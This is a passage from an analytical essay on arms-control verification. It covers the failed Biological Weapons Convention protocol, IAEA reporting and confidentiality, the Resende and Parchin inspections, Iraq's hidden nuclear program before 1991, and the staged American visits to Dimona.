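With 10,000 declared facilities and five random visits a year, each facility has a one in 2,000 chance of being visited that year. Declaring more facilities does not help unless the number of visits also rises. A government that does its weapons work in an undeclared building faces no chance of a random visit there. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

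He also thought the visits could do harm. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and its production may be efficient because of how it arranges ordinary equipment. Companies would therefore have to cover a lot and still could not be sure what a visitor had inferred. Covering so much might look suspicious, and a rival government or competitor could exploit that. He said a declaration detailed enough to catch cheats would also expose sensitive parts of the United States' biodefense program, the largest that any country had declared.

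His most sweeping claim was that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means that no amount of openness would meet the transparency requirement. Inspection would then fail even if the host had no secrets.

Kelly writes that Pfizer's anger over its experience, and later the anger of the American drug industry's trade association, also contributed to the rejection.

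### The supporters' reply

In the two days before Mahley spoke, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The case for the draft was that declarations, visits and the threat of an investigation would together make a government less certain that it could hide a weapons program. A false declaration would risk exposure, and a refusal to explain one could prompt an investigation, so the case did not depend on catching a program by luck. James Leonard, who had represented the United States in the negotiations for the original convention, told a congressional hearing that the draft was clearly imperfect but that completing it would improve American security. His words appear in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a government report on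 the hearing that also contains the testimony of Mahley (2001).

The supporters could also cite trials. By 1993, Canada and the Netherlands had practiced an inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had practiced one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996. The organizers generally reported that visitors could learn a site's purpose without acquiring its commercial secrets. The Russian visit to Evans Medical suggested the same, with visitors from a suspicious government.

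These results weaken the American claim about trade secrets, although a company may not know what a skilled visitor has worked out. Like the chemical rehearsals, they provide little evidence about cheating. Mahley's argument on that point was stronger, at least for random visits. He said much less against investigations of a named site, and he objected to other states' attempts to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. The United States was also responsible for some of the draft's weakness, since Mahley acknowledged that it had demanded elements of the biodefense provisions.

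The draft protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted members to give up their existing export controls on biological technology in exchange for a protocol, which the United States would never have accepted. But *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) says that few governments had expected Washington to reject the whole form of negotiation as well as the text.

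### What makes biology harder than chemistry

Makers of nerve agents need toxic and corrosive ingredients. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants produce these, and they need recognizable equipment. Inspectors can list the plants, visit them regularly and ask about any that a state failed to declare. Biological work has few such signs. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes grow, can produce vaccine, animal feed or a weapon, and a small one fits in an ordinary room. Around 2000, a secret Pentagon project built a small plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and produced harmless bacteria there, to see whether anyone would notice. The New York Times revealed this and other secret biodefense projects in September 2001. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, cites diplomats who said that the United States had left that work out of its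 annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Quantities also reveal less about a biological program than about a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors can check whether enough plutonium for a bomb is missing, because plutonium does not multiply. But a milligram of bacteria that doubled 20 times would become about a kilogram, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. A state could therefore keep a tiny seed stock, produce a weapon only when it wanted one, and sterilize the tanks before inspectors arrived. The convention sets no limit in grams. VEREX, a group of government experts that studied verification in the early 1990s, had to look for ways of detecting agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Inspectors must therefore judge what the material is for, much as a certifier of AI programs would have to decide what makes a program harmless.

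In biology, the secret may also be the very organism that inspectors need to test. In the earlier example of the naval laboratory, the two were separate, so the host could hide the coating while inspectors tested for the suspected nerve agent. But a company's most valuable possession may be a microbe strain it spent years improving, and anyone who takes a few living cells can grow more. Killing the sample first does not fully protect the secret, because the genetic sequence may reveal the improvements.

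A test limited to listed germs would have the same weaknesses as the restricted chemical test. A biodefense laboratory also has good reason to hold those germs, because it may grow them to test a vaccine. But the records that would prove this purpose may reveal to an enemy which germs the vaccine does not stop.

Much of the rest is know-how. Inspectors can count fermenters, but they cannot tell from a tank whether the staff know how to turn a culture into a weapon. To find out, they must question people and read notebooks, but the same people and notebooks hold the trade and defense secrets. This gives Mahley's sweeping claim some force, though the visits to Russia count against its strongest form. Inspectors there recognized an illegal program after the fact because it was enormous, had left buildings behind and had lost senior scientists to the West. A smaller program with loyal staff would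 have been much harder to recognize.

### Verification talks in 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025), two specialists at the University of Bradford, think a stronger convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. The working group's aims are more modest. Its draft would create another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August 2026, delegates were still negotiating what that group would discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the second point.

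By the end of the August session, the group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft. It is further from a result than that figure suggests, because it works by consensus and all these agreements lapse if the whole draft fails. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the hardest disputes, over trade restrictions and the role of consensus, remain open. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. If the group succeeds, members will still have to negotiate any system of visits or inspections from the beginning.

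## What the IAEA reports to member states and what it withholds

The IAEA comes closer than any other inspectorate to being a neutral certifier. It collects a great deal of evidence about nuclear programs and publishes very little of it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. For most countries, the public result was a single sentence, identical for dozens of states.

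### From the inspector's notebook to the public

Suppose an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant wipes a cloth along a pipe and notes the place and time. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that fissions most easily, from under 1 percent to a few percent for a power reactor or about 90 percent for a bomb. Dust on the cloth can show whether the plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared.

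The host already has some control over what the inspector learns. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have a safeguards agreement modeled on INFCIRC/153, a 1972 text that a 2026 briefing book reprints beside the IAEA's older rules, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968). Under INFCIRC/153, a state may object to an inspector, and the IAEA must propose someone else. The state may also ask inspectors to study its most sensitive design information on its own premises, so that the documents never go to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, lets companies request this treatment. If the commission agrees, it chooses where inspectors can consult the papers.

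The cloth goes to a laboratory, and the result goes to the Department of Safeguards in Vienna. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), marked as restricted but available online, describes the next steps. Analysts compare the particles with what computer models predict for the declared process. If the two differ, they first look for a mislabeled sample, a laboratory error or contamination, and then ask the state for an explanation. The department keeps its data on a separate network, and only staff who need the information for their duties may see it.

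Each state with a safeguards agreement has its own state evaluation group, a team of IAEA staff led by a country officer. This group checks whether the sample, the state's accounts, the inspectors' measurements, satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments are consistent with one another. Most of the material comes from states' own reports, which contained about 700,000 accounting entries in 2014. The group records its analysis in a state evaluation report, which stays inside the IAEA. A division director approves the report, and an internal committee reviews it and recommends a conclusion to the Director General.

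The Director General then presents the conclusions for all states in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the IAEA's work. Each inspected state also gets separate statements about the inspections on its territory. After discussing the annual report, the Board authorizes the IAEA to publish a short Safeguards Statement, some background and a summary. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026) supported this "partial release" of the report for 2025.

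If the dust matched the declaration, the public would learn only that the IAEA had taken another sample that year. If it did not match but the state had a convincing explanation, the public would probably learn no more. An outsider therefore cannot tell a state whose records were always in order from one that had to explain many discrepancies.

### The secrecy clauses

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. This duty continues after they leave. The article also forbids them to take instructions from any government.

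Paragraph 5 of the 1972 text also requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect each inspected state's commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, organization or person, except for specific information it must share with the Board to do its job. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree. Under the slightly looser 1968 rules, the Board could publish summarized lists of safeguarded items without asking those states.

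States negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, after Iraq had hidden a weapons program from inspectors. It gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. Under Article 7, the host may ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety and physical security, or information that would help someone build a bomb. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including rules for staff contracts and suspected breaches, which the Board must approve and periodically review.

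Unlike the chemical treaty, Article 7 has no general category for national security secrets. A state that wants to cover a radar at a military base would have to argue that the radar falls into one of the listed categories. The United States dealt with this by adding a national security exclusion to its own protocol.

### The grades of conclusion

The wording of the IAEA's conclusion about a state depends on which agreement the state has signed and how much the agency has been able to check. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the first two numbers in the table, for 2025. The others come from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the published statement by the Egyptian news site El Balad, or follow from the summary's totals.

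| Conclusion | States | What it does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 | That the state could not build a bomb later, or does not want one |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, in a state with an Additional Protocol | 63 | That the state has nothing undeclared, which the IAEA is still evaluating |
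| The same, in a state without a protocol | 32 | That the state has nothing undeclared, which the IAEA lacks the access to establish |
| Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Anything about the rest of the country's nuclear program |
| Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) | 5 | Anything about other facilities, including weapons plants |
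| No conclusion, because of an outdated agreement | 11 | Either compliance or a violation |

These groups make up 189 of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards. The other is Iran, where the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. The 11 states without a conclusion have little or no declared nuclear material and an early version of what the IAEA calls a small quantities protocol. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) explains that this version suspends the state's duty to file an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to check it. The IAEA may therefore reach no conclusion about a state with almost nothing to inspect, even though it reaches a favorable one about a few buildings in a nuclear-armed state.

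The IAEA infers the broader conclusion from finding no indication that the state has diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. It concludes "on that basis" that all the material remained in peaceful use, but acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. The conclusion covers a past year, and the analysis behind it does not try to judge the state's intentions.

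A state can receive a lower grade without being suspected of wrongdoing. Ukraine again missed the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material, though the IAEA found no sign of a proliferation problem. But states value the top grade. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) presented the United Arab Emirates' fourth broader conclusion in a row as the IAEA's highest assurance. Grades thus give states some reason to accept more inspection, because the broader conclusion requires an Additional Protocol. Morocco received that conclusion for the first time in 2024, according to the IAEA.

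### Reports on a state under investigation

The Board gets much more detail when it is investigating a particular state. In May 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three named places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It also described how Iran had cleaned up sites and shut out experienced inspectors. Paragraph 5 allows such disclosures because the Board needs the facts to decide what to do.

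These reports are formally restricted, but journalists usually have them within hours. On 4 June 2026, AFP quoted a confidential report on Iran dated the same day (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*, 2026). Reuters had also seen that report and a second one issued that day (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, posted the first report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board often lifts the restriction later, as it did for another report on Iran at its meeting on 20 November 2025, according to the released copy (IAEA, 2025).

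The IAEA therefore has to assume that the public and hostile governments will read each report, which may make the agency more cautious. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, complained that the June 2026 report gave much less information about where Iran's enriched uranium was than Director General Rafael Grossi had already given in interviews. The institute also wanted information on other tunnels where the uranium might be buried. That information would help outsiders judge how serious the danger was, but a government planning an air strike would also want it.

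### Intelligence from other governments

Governments also give the IAEA secret information about one another, including records of suspicious purchases and intelligence from their spies. The 2014 paper says this is a very small part of the IAEA's information but can be important. Some of it has proved accurate and some has lacked credibility. Staff compare each tip with their other information, and their first step is to raise the matter with the state concerned.

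In 2009, press reports claimed that the IAEA was withholding evidence about Iran's nuclear activities. The IAEA (2009) replied that it had told the Board about all the outside information that it had checked and corroborated and that the supplying government had agreed Iran could see. It added that no other information on Iran had completed the agency's checks.

The IAEA's 2009 denial was narrower than it may have seemed, because it left open the possibility that the agency held a great deal of information it had not finished checking. In November 2011, the IAEA sent the Board a long annex on suspected Iranian weapons work. The IAEA said in it that more than ten member states had contributed information and that one set of documents exceeded a thousand pages. This does not prove that the 2009 statement was false, since the IAEA had gathered and checked more material in the meantime. Publishing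 raw intelligence in 2009 could have given official backing to a forgery.

The second condition protects the supplier but can put the accused state at a disadvantage. A government may let the IAEA read a document but forbid it to give the accused state a copy, perhaps because the copy would reveal who stole it. The accused state then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence, which may be hard even if it is innocent. If the IAEA respects the condition and says nothing about the document, the Board may miss a real warning. A certifier that accepts intelligence from the inspected state's rivals has to choose between these risks, and its choice affects whether the inspected state regards it as neutral.

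### Brazil's screened centrifuges

In early 2004, IAEA inspectors visited an enrichment plant that Brazil was completing at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and found the centrifuges hidden behind panels. A centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design, which reportedly used magnetic bearings to reduce friction. Brazil had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, so the two sides had to settle how much inspectors could see under the ordinary safeguards rules. In November they agreed that Brazil would keep the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around them.

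Inspectors could still check the plant's accounts without seeing a rotor. Suppose that it takes in $F$ kilograms of uranium and turns out $P$ kilograms of enriched product and $W$ kilograms of waste. If $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$ are the shares of uranium-235 in each, then, apart from small losses and material still in the pipes,

$$F = P + W, \qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W.$$

Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235. A plant that enriches it to 4 percent for fuel and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste should produce about 111 kilograms of fuel from 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure their contents. If the operator has secretly removed bomb-grade uranium, the declared cylinders will contain too little uranium-235. Seeing the pipes also helps, because an operator who wants bomb-grade uranium usually has to connect the centrifuges differently or run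 the product through them again. Wipe samples can reveal particles that are too highly enriched.

The sums would still balance if the operator brought in undeclared uranium and removed everything made from it. Inspectors who cannot examine a machine because it is covered may underestimate its capacity and not realize that the plant has time to process a secret batch between declared ones. Surprise visits and wipe samples reduce this danger but do not eliminate it.

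Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, criticized Brazil's position in *Science* in October 2004. They estimated that the plant's first stage could make enough bomb-grade uranium for five or six warheads a year if Brazil chose to. They also suspected that the panels might hide signs that the design had come from a European company. Other critics feared that Iran would demand the same treatment.

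The criticism about capacity concerns something the inspectors had to find out. They did not need to know where the design came from, because a safeguards agreement covers what happens to nuclear material, not who invented the machine. On that point, the panels may have worked as managed access should, by hiding information the inspectors did not need.

### The sampling at Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a steel chamber in a building there for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. In early 2012 it asked to visit the building, and Iran refused. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and renovating the building.

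In July 2015, Iran concluded a nuclear deal with six powers and agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle old questions about weapons work. A separate arrangement covered the Parchin site, and the IAEA kept it confidential. In August, the Associated Press published what it said was a draft, under which Iranians would take samples themselves and provide photographs and videos of the site. Director General Yukiya Amano said he had a legal obligation not to release the arrangement and rejected the suggestion that he had handed the inspection to Iran.

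Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building briefly on 20 September. They saw signs of recent renovation and no equipment. Iran said its own experts had taken the samples without inspectors present. The IAEA said it had monitored the process by established procedures and could vouch for the samples.

The IAEA reported its results in detail in December 2015. It had found no chamber. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. But the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives, and the IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. The Board closed the investigation later that month. In June 2016, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American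 officials thought the particles were probably linked to past weapons work.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards who led the Iran investigation until 2010, said he could think of no earlier case in which a country under investigation had been allowed to investigate itself. Republicans in Congress objected to having to judge the nuclear deal without seeing a document that might affect it. Defenders replied that an inspector can supervise sampling without touching the sample, and that host countries sometimes handle samples themselves at sensitive sites.

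That defense is reasonable if the supervision is good, for example if cameras follow each cloth from its sealed packet to the wall and into a sealed bag. But the public could not check whether it was. The covers at Resende protected a machine, while the secrecy at Parchin also extended to the inspection method. Little in the published draft looked useful to an attacker, so keeping it secret probably reduced trust in the IAEA more than it improved Iran's security. The December report restored some of that trust by disclosing the awkward findings as well as the reassuring ones. The long delay had harmed the evidence more than the sampling method had.

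### Should the IAEA publish more?

Heinonen has long argued that the IAEA should report more fully. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington think tank where he was then an adviser, makes the case using the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The edition for 2000 showed how often inspectors had met their own goals. They had fully met the goal for checking quantities in 88 percent of cases at 276 facilities with material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. That edition also analyzed the failures, without naming the facility or the country. The edition for 2010 gave fewer results, and the edition for 2015 gave none, though it still reported how much work inspectors had done, listing numbers of inspections and the days spent on them.

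The missing results matter because the same favorable sentence can rest on strong or weak checks. The IAEA has set the chance of detecting a diversion at a declared facility at 90, 50 or 20 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Suppose that a rival thinks there is a probability $p$ that a state has diverted material, and that inspectors would detect a diversion with probability $d$ and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to

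$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If the rival starts with a 10 percent estimate that material has been diverted, a check that finds nothing lowers that estimate to about 1 percent if it had a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion, but only to about 8 percent if it had a 20 percent chance. The IAEA would report no indication of diversion in both cases. Inspections can also fall well short of what was planned. In 2010, inspectors met their objectives at only 23 of the 31 conversion and fuel plants they evaluated in a group of states that all had the broader conclusion. FDD grants that a missed goal is not evidence of cheating, but a rival deciding how much to rely on the conclusion would want to know about it.

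The IAEA said in its 2009 statement that its reports cannot include every technical detail and that member states can ask for more at closed briefings. The briefings help governments but not the public. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding totals, since the edition for 2000 gave results by type of facility without identifying anyone.

A better defense is that the older figures had become less useful. The IAEA used to apply a uniform checklist to each type of facility. It now draws up a separate plan for many states and assesses the country as a whole, including whether it might have hidden plants, and a score for declared reactors is weak evidence about those. FDD accepts that this explains some of the change. But the IAEA said in its 2014 paper that performance results would still appear in the annual report, and its revised procedure for states with the broader conclusion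 sets performance targets for detecting each step on a possible route to a bomb. The agency could publish how often it met those targets across a group of states.

Publishing the results state by state would be more dangerous, because a government that wanted to cheat could see where inspectors were falling short. States might also cooperate less if every temporary problem became public. These objections apply much less to publishing totals for large groups of states, and on that point Heinonen and FDD have the stronger case.

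## Iraq's clean inspection record before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1972. Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had spent about ten years trying to build a bomb. Much of the work had started at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered.

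### What the inspectors checked

The inspectors were mainly concerned with reactor fuel. Tuwaitha had a small Soviet reactor and a French complex called Tamuz, better known abroad as Osirak. Both ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. In *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), Gruemm, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, described the checks in unusual detail. In June 1980, inspectors watched the French fuel arrive, counted it and measured its enrichment. They came back in January 1981, during Iraq's war with Iran, and checked the fuel at night under a blackout.

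Israel bombed the main Tamuz reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had run. That November, two inspectors accounted for the Soviet reactor's fuel and all 39 French fuel assemblies, which held about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They checked the stores of natural and depleted uranium, and Iraq also invited them to see its yellowcake, a uranium concentrate exempt from inspection until purified.

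The IAEA planned two or three inspections a year. It estimated that a state needed 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a first bomb, and it based the number of visits to each reactor on the amount of fuel there. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, which the agency commissioned, neither reactor had 25 kilograms, which was presumably why Iraq received only two visits a year before the war. But the reactors stood on the same site and together had more than 25 kilograms. Fischer calculates that the IAEA would have visited at least four times a year if it had added the two stocks together.

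Inspectors saw very little of the rest of Tuwaitha, which had hundreds of buildings. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, a veteran of the IAEA's work in Iraq lists the four places they could enter: the Soviet reactor, a small French one that had survived the bombing, a store for fresh fuel and a tiny pilot plant for making fuel. After the Israeli attack, Iraq surrounded the site with an earth bank at least 30 meters high to protect it from low-flying aircraft. The bank also made it harder for visitors to see what was going on.

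### What the IAEA said about Iraq

After the November 1981 visit, the IAEA said its inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq was breaking its safeguards agreement. Its reports were still favorable nine years later. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, mentions an inspection in early April 1990. Inspectors returned that November, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A British minister told Parliament the following month that the IAEA had announced on 27 November that the inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards (Hansard 1990). Shortly before the war, the agency also publicly called Iraq's respect for safeguards "exemplary," according to the political scientist Hymans (2014).

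The favorable inspections of 1980 and early 1981 had not reassured Israel. Two days after the bombing, the IAEA's Director General told the Board of Governors that a country outside the treaty had "evidently not felt assured by our findings." Gruemm argued that Iraq could not have used the reactor to make plutonium secretly, because it would have had to rearrange the core in ways any inspector could see and would have needed several loads of French fuel a year. But the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman pointed out that Iraq could leave the treaty at three months' notice. Better inspection could not have resolved that worry, which was about what Iraq might do later.

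The bombing may also have made Iraq more dangerous. Fischer dates the start of the secret weapons program to about 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Iraq to pursue weapons with more determination and hide the work better.

### What Iraq had hidden

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its means of making nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors soon had the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq's April declaration listed only the nuclear material it had already declared under safeguards, according to FAS, an American research group.

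The first inspectors arrived in May. Demetrius Perricos, one of their leaders, had been able to show his team only one aerial photograph of Tuwaitha, which showed a large area behind the earth bank that no inspector had visited. In another PNNL interview, he recalls that they found huge magnets at the site, which the Iraqis said were for physics experiments, and laboratories with a lot of uranium.

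Other inspectors went to Tarmiya, a plant with a very large power supply. They took photographs and came back thinking it was a chemical works. In Vienna, a veteran of the American atomic bomb project sorted the photographs into two piles. He said one pile showed halls for enriching uranium to about 5 percent, and the other showed halls for enriching it further. He recognized the layout from Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium during the Second World War.

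The magnets at Tuwaitha and the halls at Tarmiya belonged to the same project. Iraq was separating uranium electromagnetically, a method the United States had long since abandoned as inefficient. When a defecting Iraqi scientist described the project in early 1991, his claim seemed incredible. The machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge $q$, accelerates them through a voltage $U$ and bends their path with a magnetic field $B$. An atom of mass $m$ then follows a curve of radius

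$$r=\frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{2mU}{q}}.$$

Since $\sqrt{235/238}\approx 0.994$, uranium-235 follows a curve with a radius about 0.6 percent smaller than uranium-238's. If the radius is one meter, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle, and separate containers can collect them. Each machine produces very little, so a bomb program needs many magnets and a lot of electricity.

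In June, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a site while trucks took the separators away. By the end of October, the inspectors had also uncovered work on centrifuges, a chemical method of enrichment, a program to design a bomb, and a few grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission responsible for Iraq's other banned weapons, estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months. But in 1992, after reading the captured documents, a group of weapon designers from four nuclear-armed states reportedly thought that Iraq had been at least three years from a crude bomb.

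### The plan to seize the safeguarded fuel

In August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a large number of documents it had hidden. They showed that Iraq had planned to make a single bomb from the reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors were counting. Iraq started this crash program after invading Kuwait, according to exportcontrols.info. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that Iraqi officials later admitted they had intended to divert the fuel after the November 1990 inspection and enrich it further.

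The inspection schedule would have helped Iraq, because with only two visits a year it could expect no inspectors to check the fuel until the following spring. The announcement of 27 November was correct about the fuel, but Iraq was preparing to take it. Fischer thinks that four visits a year would have let the IAEA detect an attempt within three months instead of six.

The coalition started bombing in January 1991. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported that Iraqi staff moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland, where inspectors found it after the war. Work on the weapon itself appears to have stopped at the end of January, according to a later IAEA report.

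### Why the inspections missed it

The inspectors' mandate explains most of the failure at Tuwaitha. Under the safeguards rules of the early 1970s, inspectors on routine visits tracked declared nuclear material at agreed points in each plant. The West European countries that ran their own joint safeguards system had pressed hard for this limit. Routine inspections did not cover a magnet with no declared uranium in it, even if it was in the building next door. The rules also allowed the IAEA to ask for a special inspection anywhere in a country if it thought the government's information was inadequate. But the IAEA had never used this power to look for undeclared material, so in practice its inspections covered much less than the rules allowed.

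Iraq's cooperation made it easier to overlook what inspectors did not see. Staff at Tuwaitha took inspectors to the right rooms, and the declared fuel was always there. David Kay, who led several inspections after the war, thought Baghdad had cleverly manipulated the earlier ones. A host can hide a weapons program while answering every question honestly if inspectors ask only about declared fuel.

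Other governments could have told the inspectors where to look. Before the war, reports circulated that Iraq had bought centrifuge parts abroad, chiefly in Germany. But governments were reluctant to share intelligence with international organizations because this might expose their sources or reveal their satellites' capabilities. How much sharing would have helped is uncertain. Michael Wilson, who represented Australia on the Board from 1988 to 1993, points out in an essay published by the IAEA that national intelligence agencies had also failed to detect the program. The agencies might still have learned more by comparing their fragments of intelligence with what inspectors knew about Tuwaitha.

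Institutional caution is harder to measure. Wilson doubts that the Board would have supported a special inspection in the 1980s, when several major powers favored Iraq in its war with Iran. He also reasons that the IAEA had no evidence of a secret program, since it never expressed any concern. His point about politics is convincing, but the agency's silence is weak evidence that it had none. The reports about centrifuge parts gave it at least a reason to ask questions, and an inspectorate that expects its members to refuse support has a reason to keep its suspicions to itself or to avoid looking hard for evidence.

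### Were the IAEA's statements true?

The usual defense of the IAEA is that its statements were true within their scope. Fischer writes that routine inspections were adequate to show that Iraq had not diverted a significant amount of declared material, and that the secret program had used none of it. Later checks support him, since by mid-1993 the IAEA had accounted for all the nuclear material that was under safeguards before the war.

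This defense covers the statement of November 1990 but not the word "exemplary." Iraq's agreement required it to declare all its nuclear material, so praising its respect for safeguards implied that it had no undeclared material, and the inspectors had no basis for that. In July 1991, the Board found that Iraq had broken its agreement, the first such finding against any country. Iraq was then a member of the Board and was the only one to oppose the resolution.

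Even the accurate statement was easy to misread, because most people wanted to know whether Iraq was building a bomb. The earlier formula for an inspection that finds nothing shows how little it should have changed their minds. As an illustration, not an estimate for Iraq, suppose that a rival sees a 20 percent chance of a covert program and that inspections of declared sites have a 9 percent chance of detecting it. A clean report then lowers the rival's estimate only to

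$$\frac{0.20\times 0.91}{1-0.20\times 0.09}\approx 18.5\%.$$

With a 60 percent chance of detection, the same report would lower it to about 9 percent.

A long series of clean reports does little to make up for weak inspections if inspectors enter the same four buildings each time, because they are largely repeating one check. If the program is in a fifth building, all 20 visits will miss it, and the rival's estimate should stay close to 18.5 percent. If each of the 20 inspections instead had a separate 9 percent chance of finding the program, together they would have about an 85 percent chance, and 20 clean reports would lower the estimate to below 4 percent.

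### The staged visits to Dimona

Gruemm asked in 1981 why Israel, if it doubted the IAEA's ability to detect cheating, did not put its own Dimona reactor under safeguards. Israel had already shown at Dimona how a host can mislead visitors it admits. After the United States discovered the reactor in 1960, President John F. Kennedy pressed Israel to admit American scientists, who visited nearly every year from 1961 to 1969. Israel controlled the timing and kept the visits short.

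The Americans reported no sign of weapons work, but Dimona had an underground plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave a British newspaper photographs taken inside the plant. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1991 that the Israelis had built a false control room for the American visitors and bricked up the way down to the plant.

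In these visits, the United States acted partly as a neutral certifier. With Israel's permission, it used the favorable conclusion of the 1961 visit to reassure Egypt, which feared an Israeli bomb. But the United States was Israel's friend, and its leaders had diplomatic reasons to avoid confronting Israel over what the scientists had not been shown.

Iraq could hide its program at Tuwaitha in the 1980s without such elaborate staging, because the fuel that inspectors saw was real and they had no routine right to enter the other buildings. Wider access might well have exposed the program, but the visitors to Dimona also needed independent evidence to check what they saw. Samples from the ventilation system, for example, might have revealed that someone was processing used fuel nearby.

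### The reforms after 1991

In July 1991, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, told the Board that inspectors could expect to find secret programs if they had information about where to look, a clear right to go there at short notice, and support from the Security Council if a state refused. Over the next two years, the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked members to report more of their nuclear trade. It also approved the use of intelligence from governments, although some officials and academics feared that this would make the IAEA too dependent on the United States. The Board declined to pay for extra staff to assess the intelligence.

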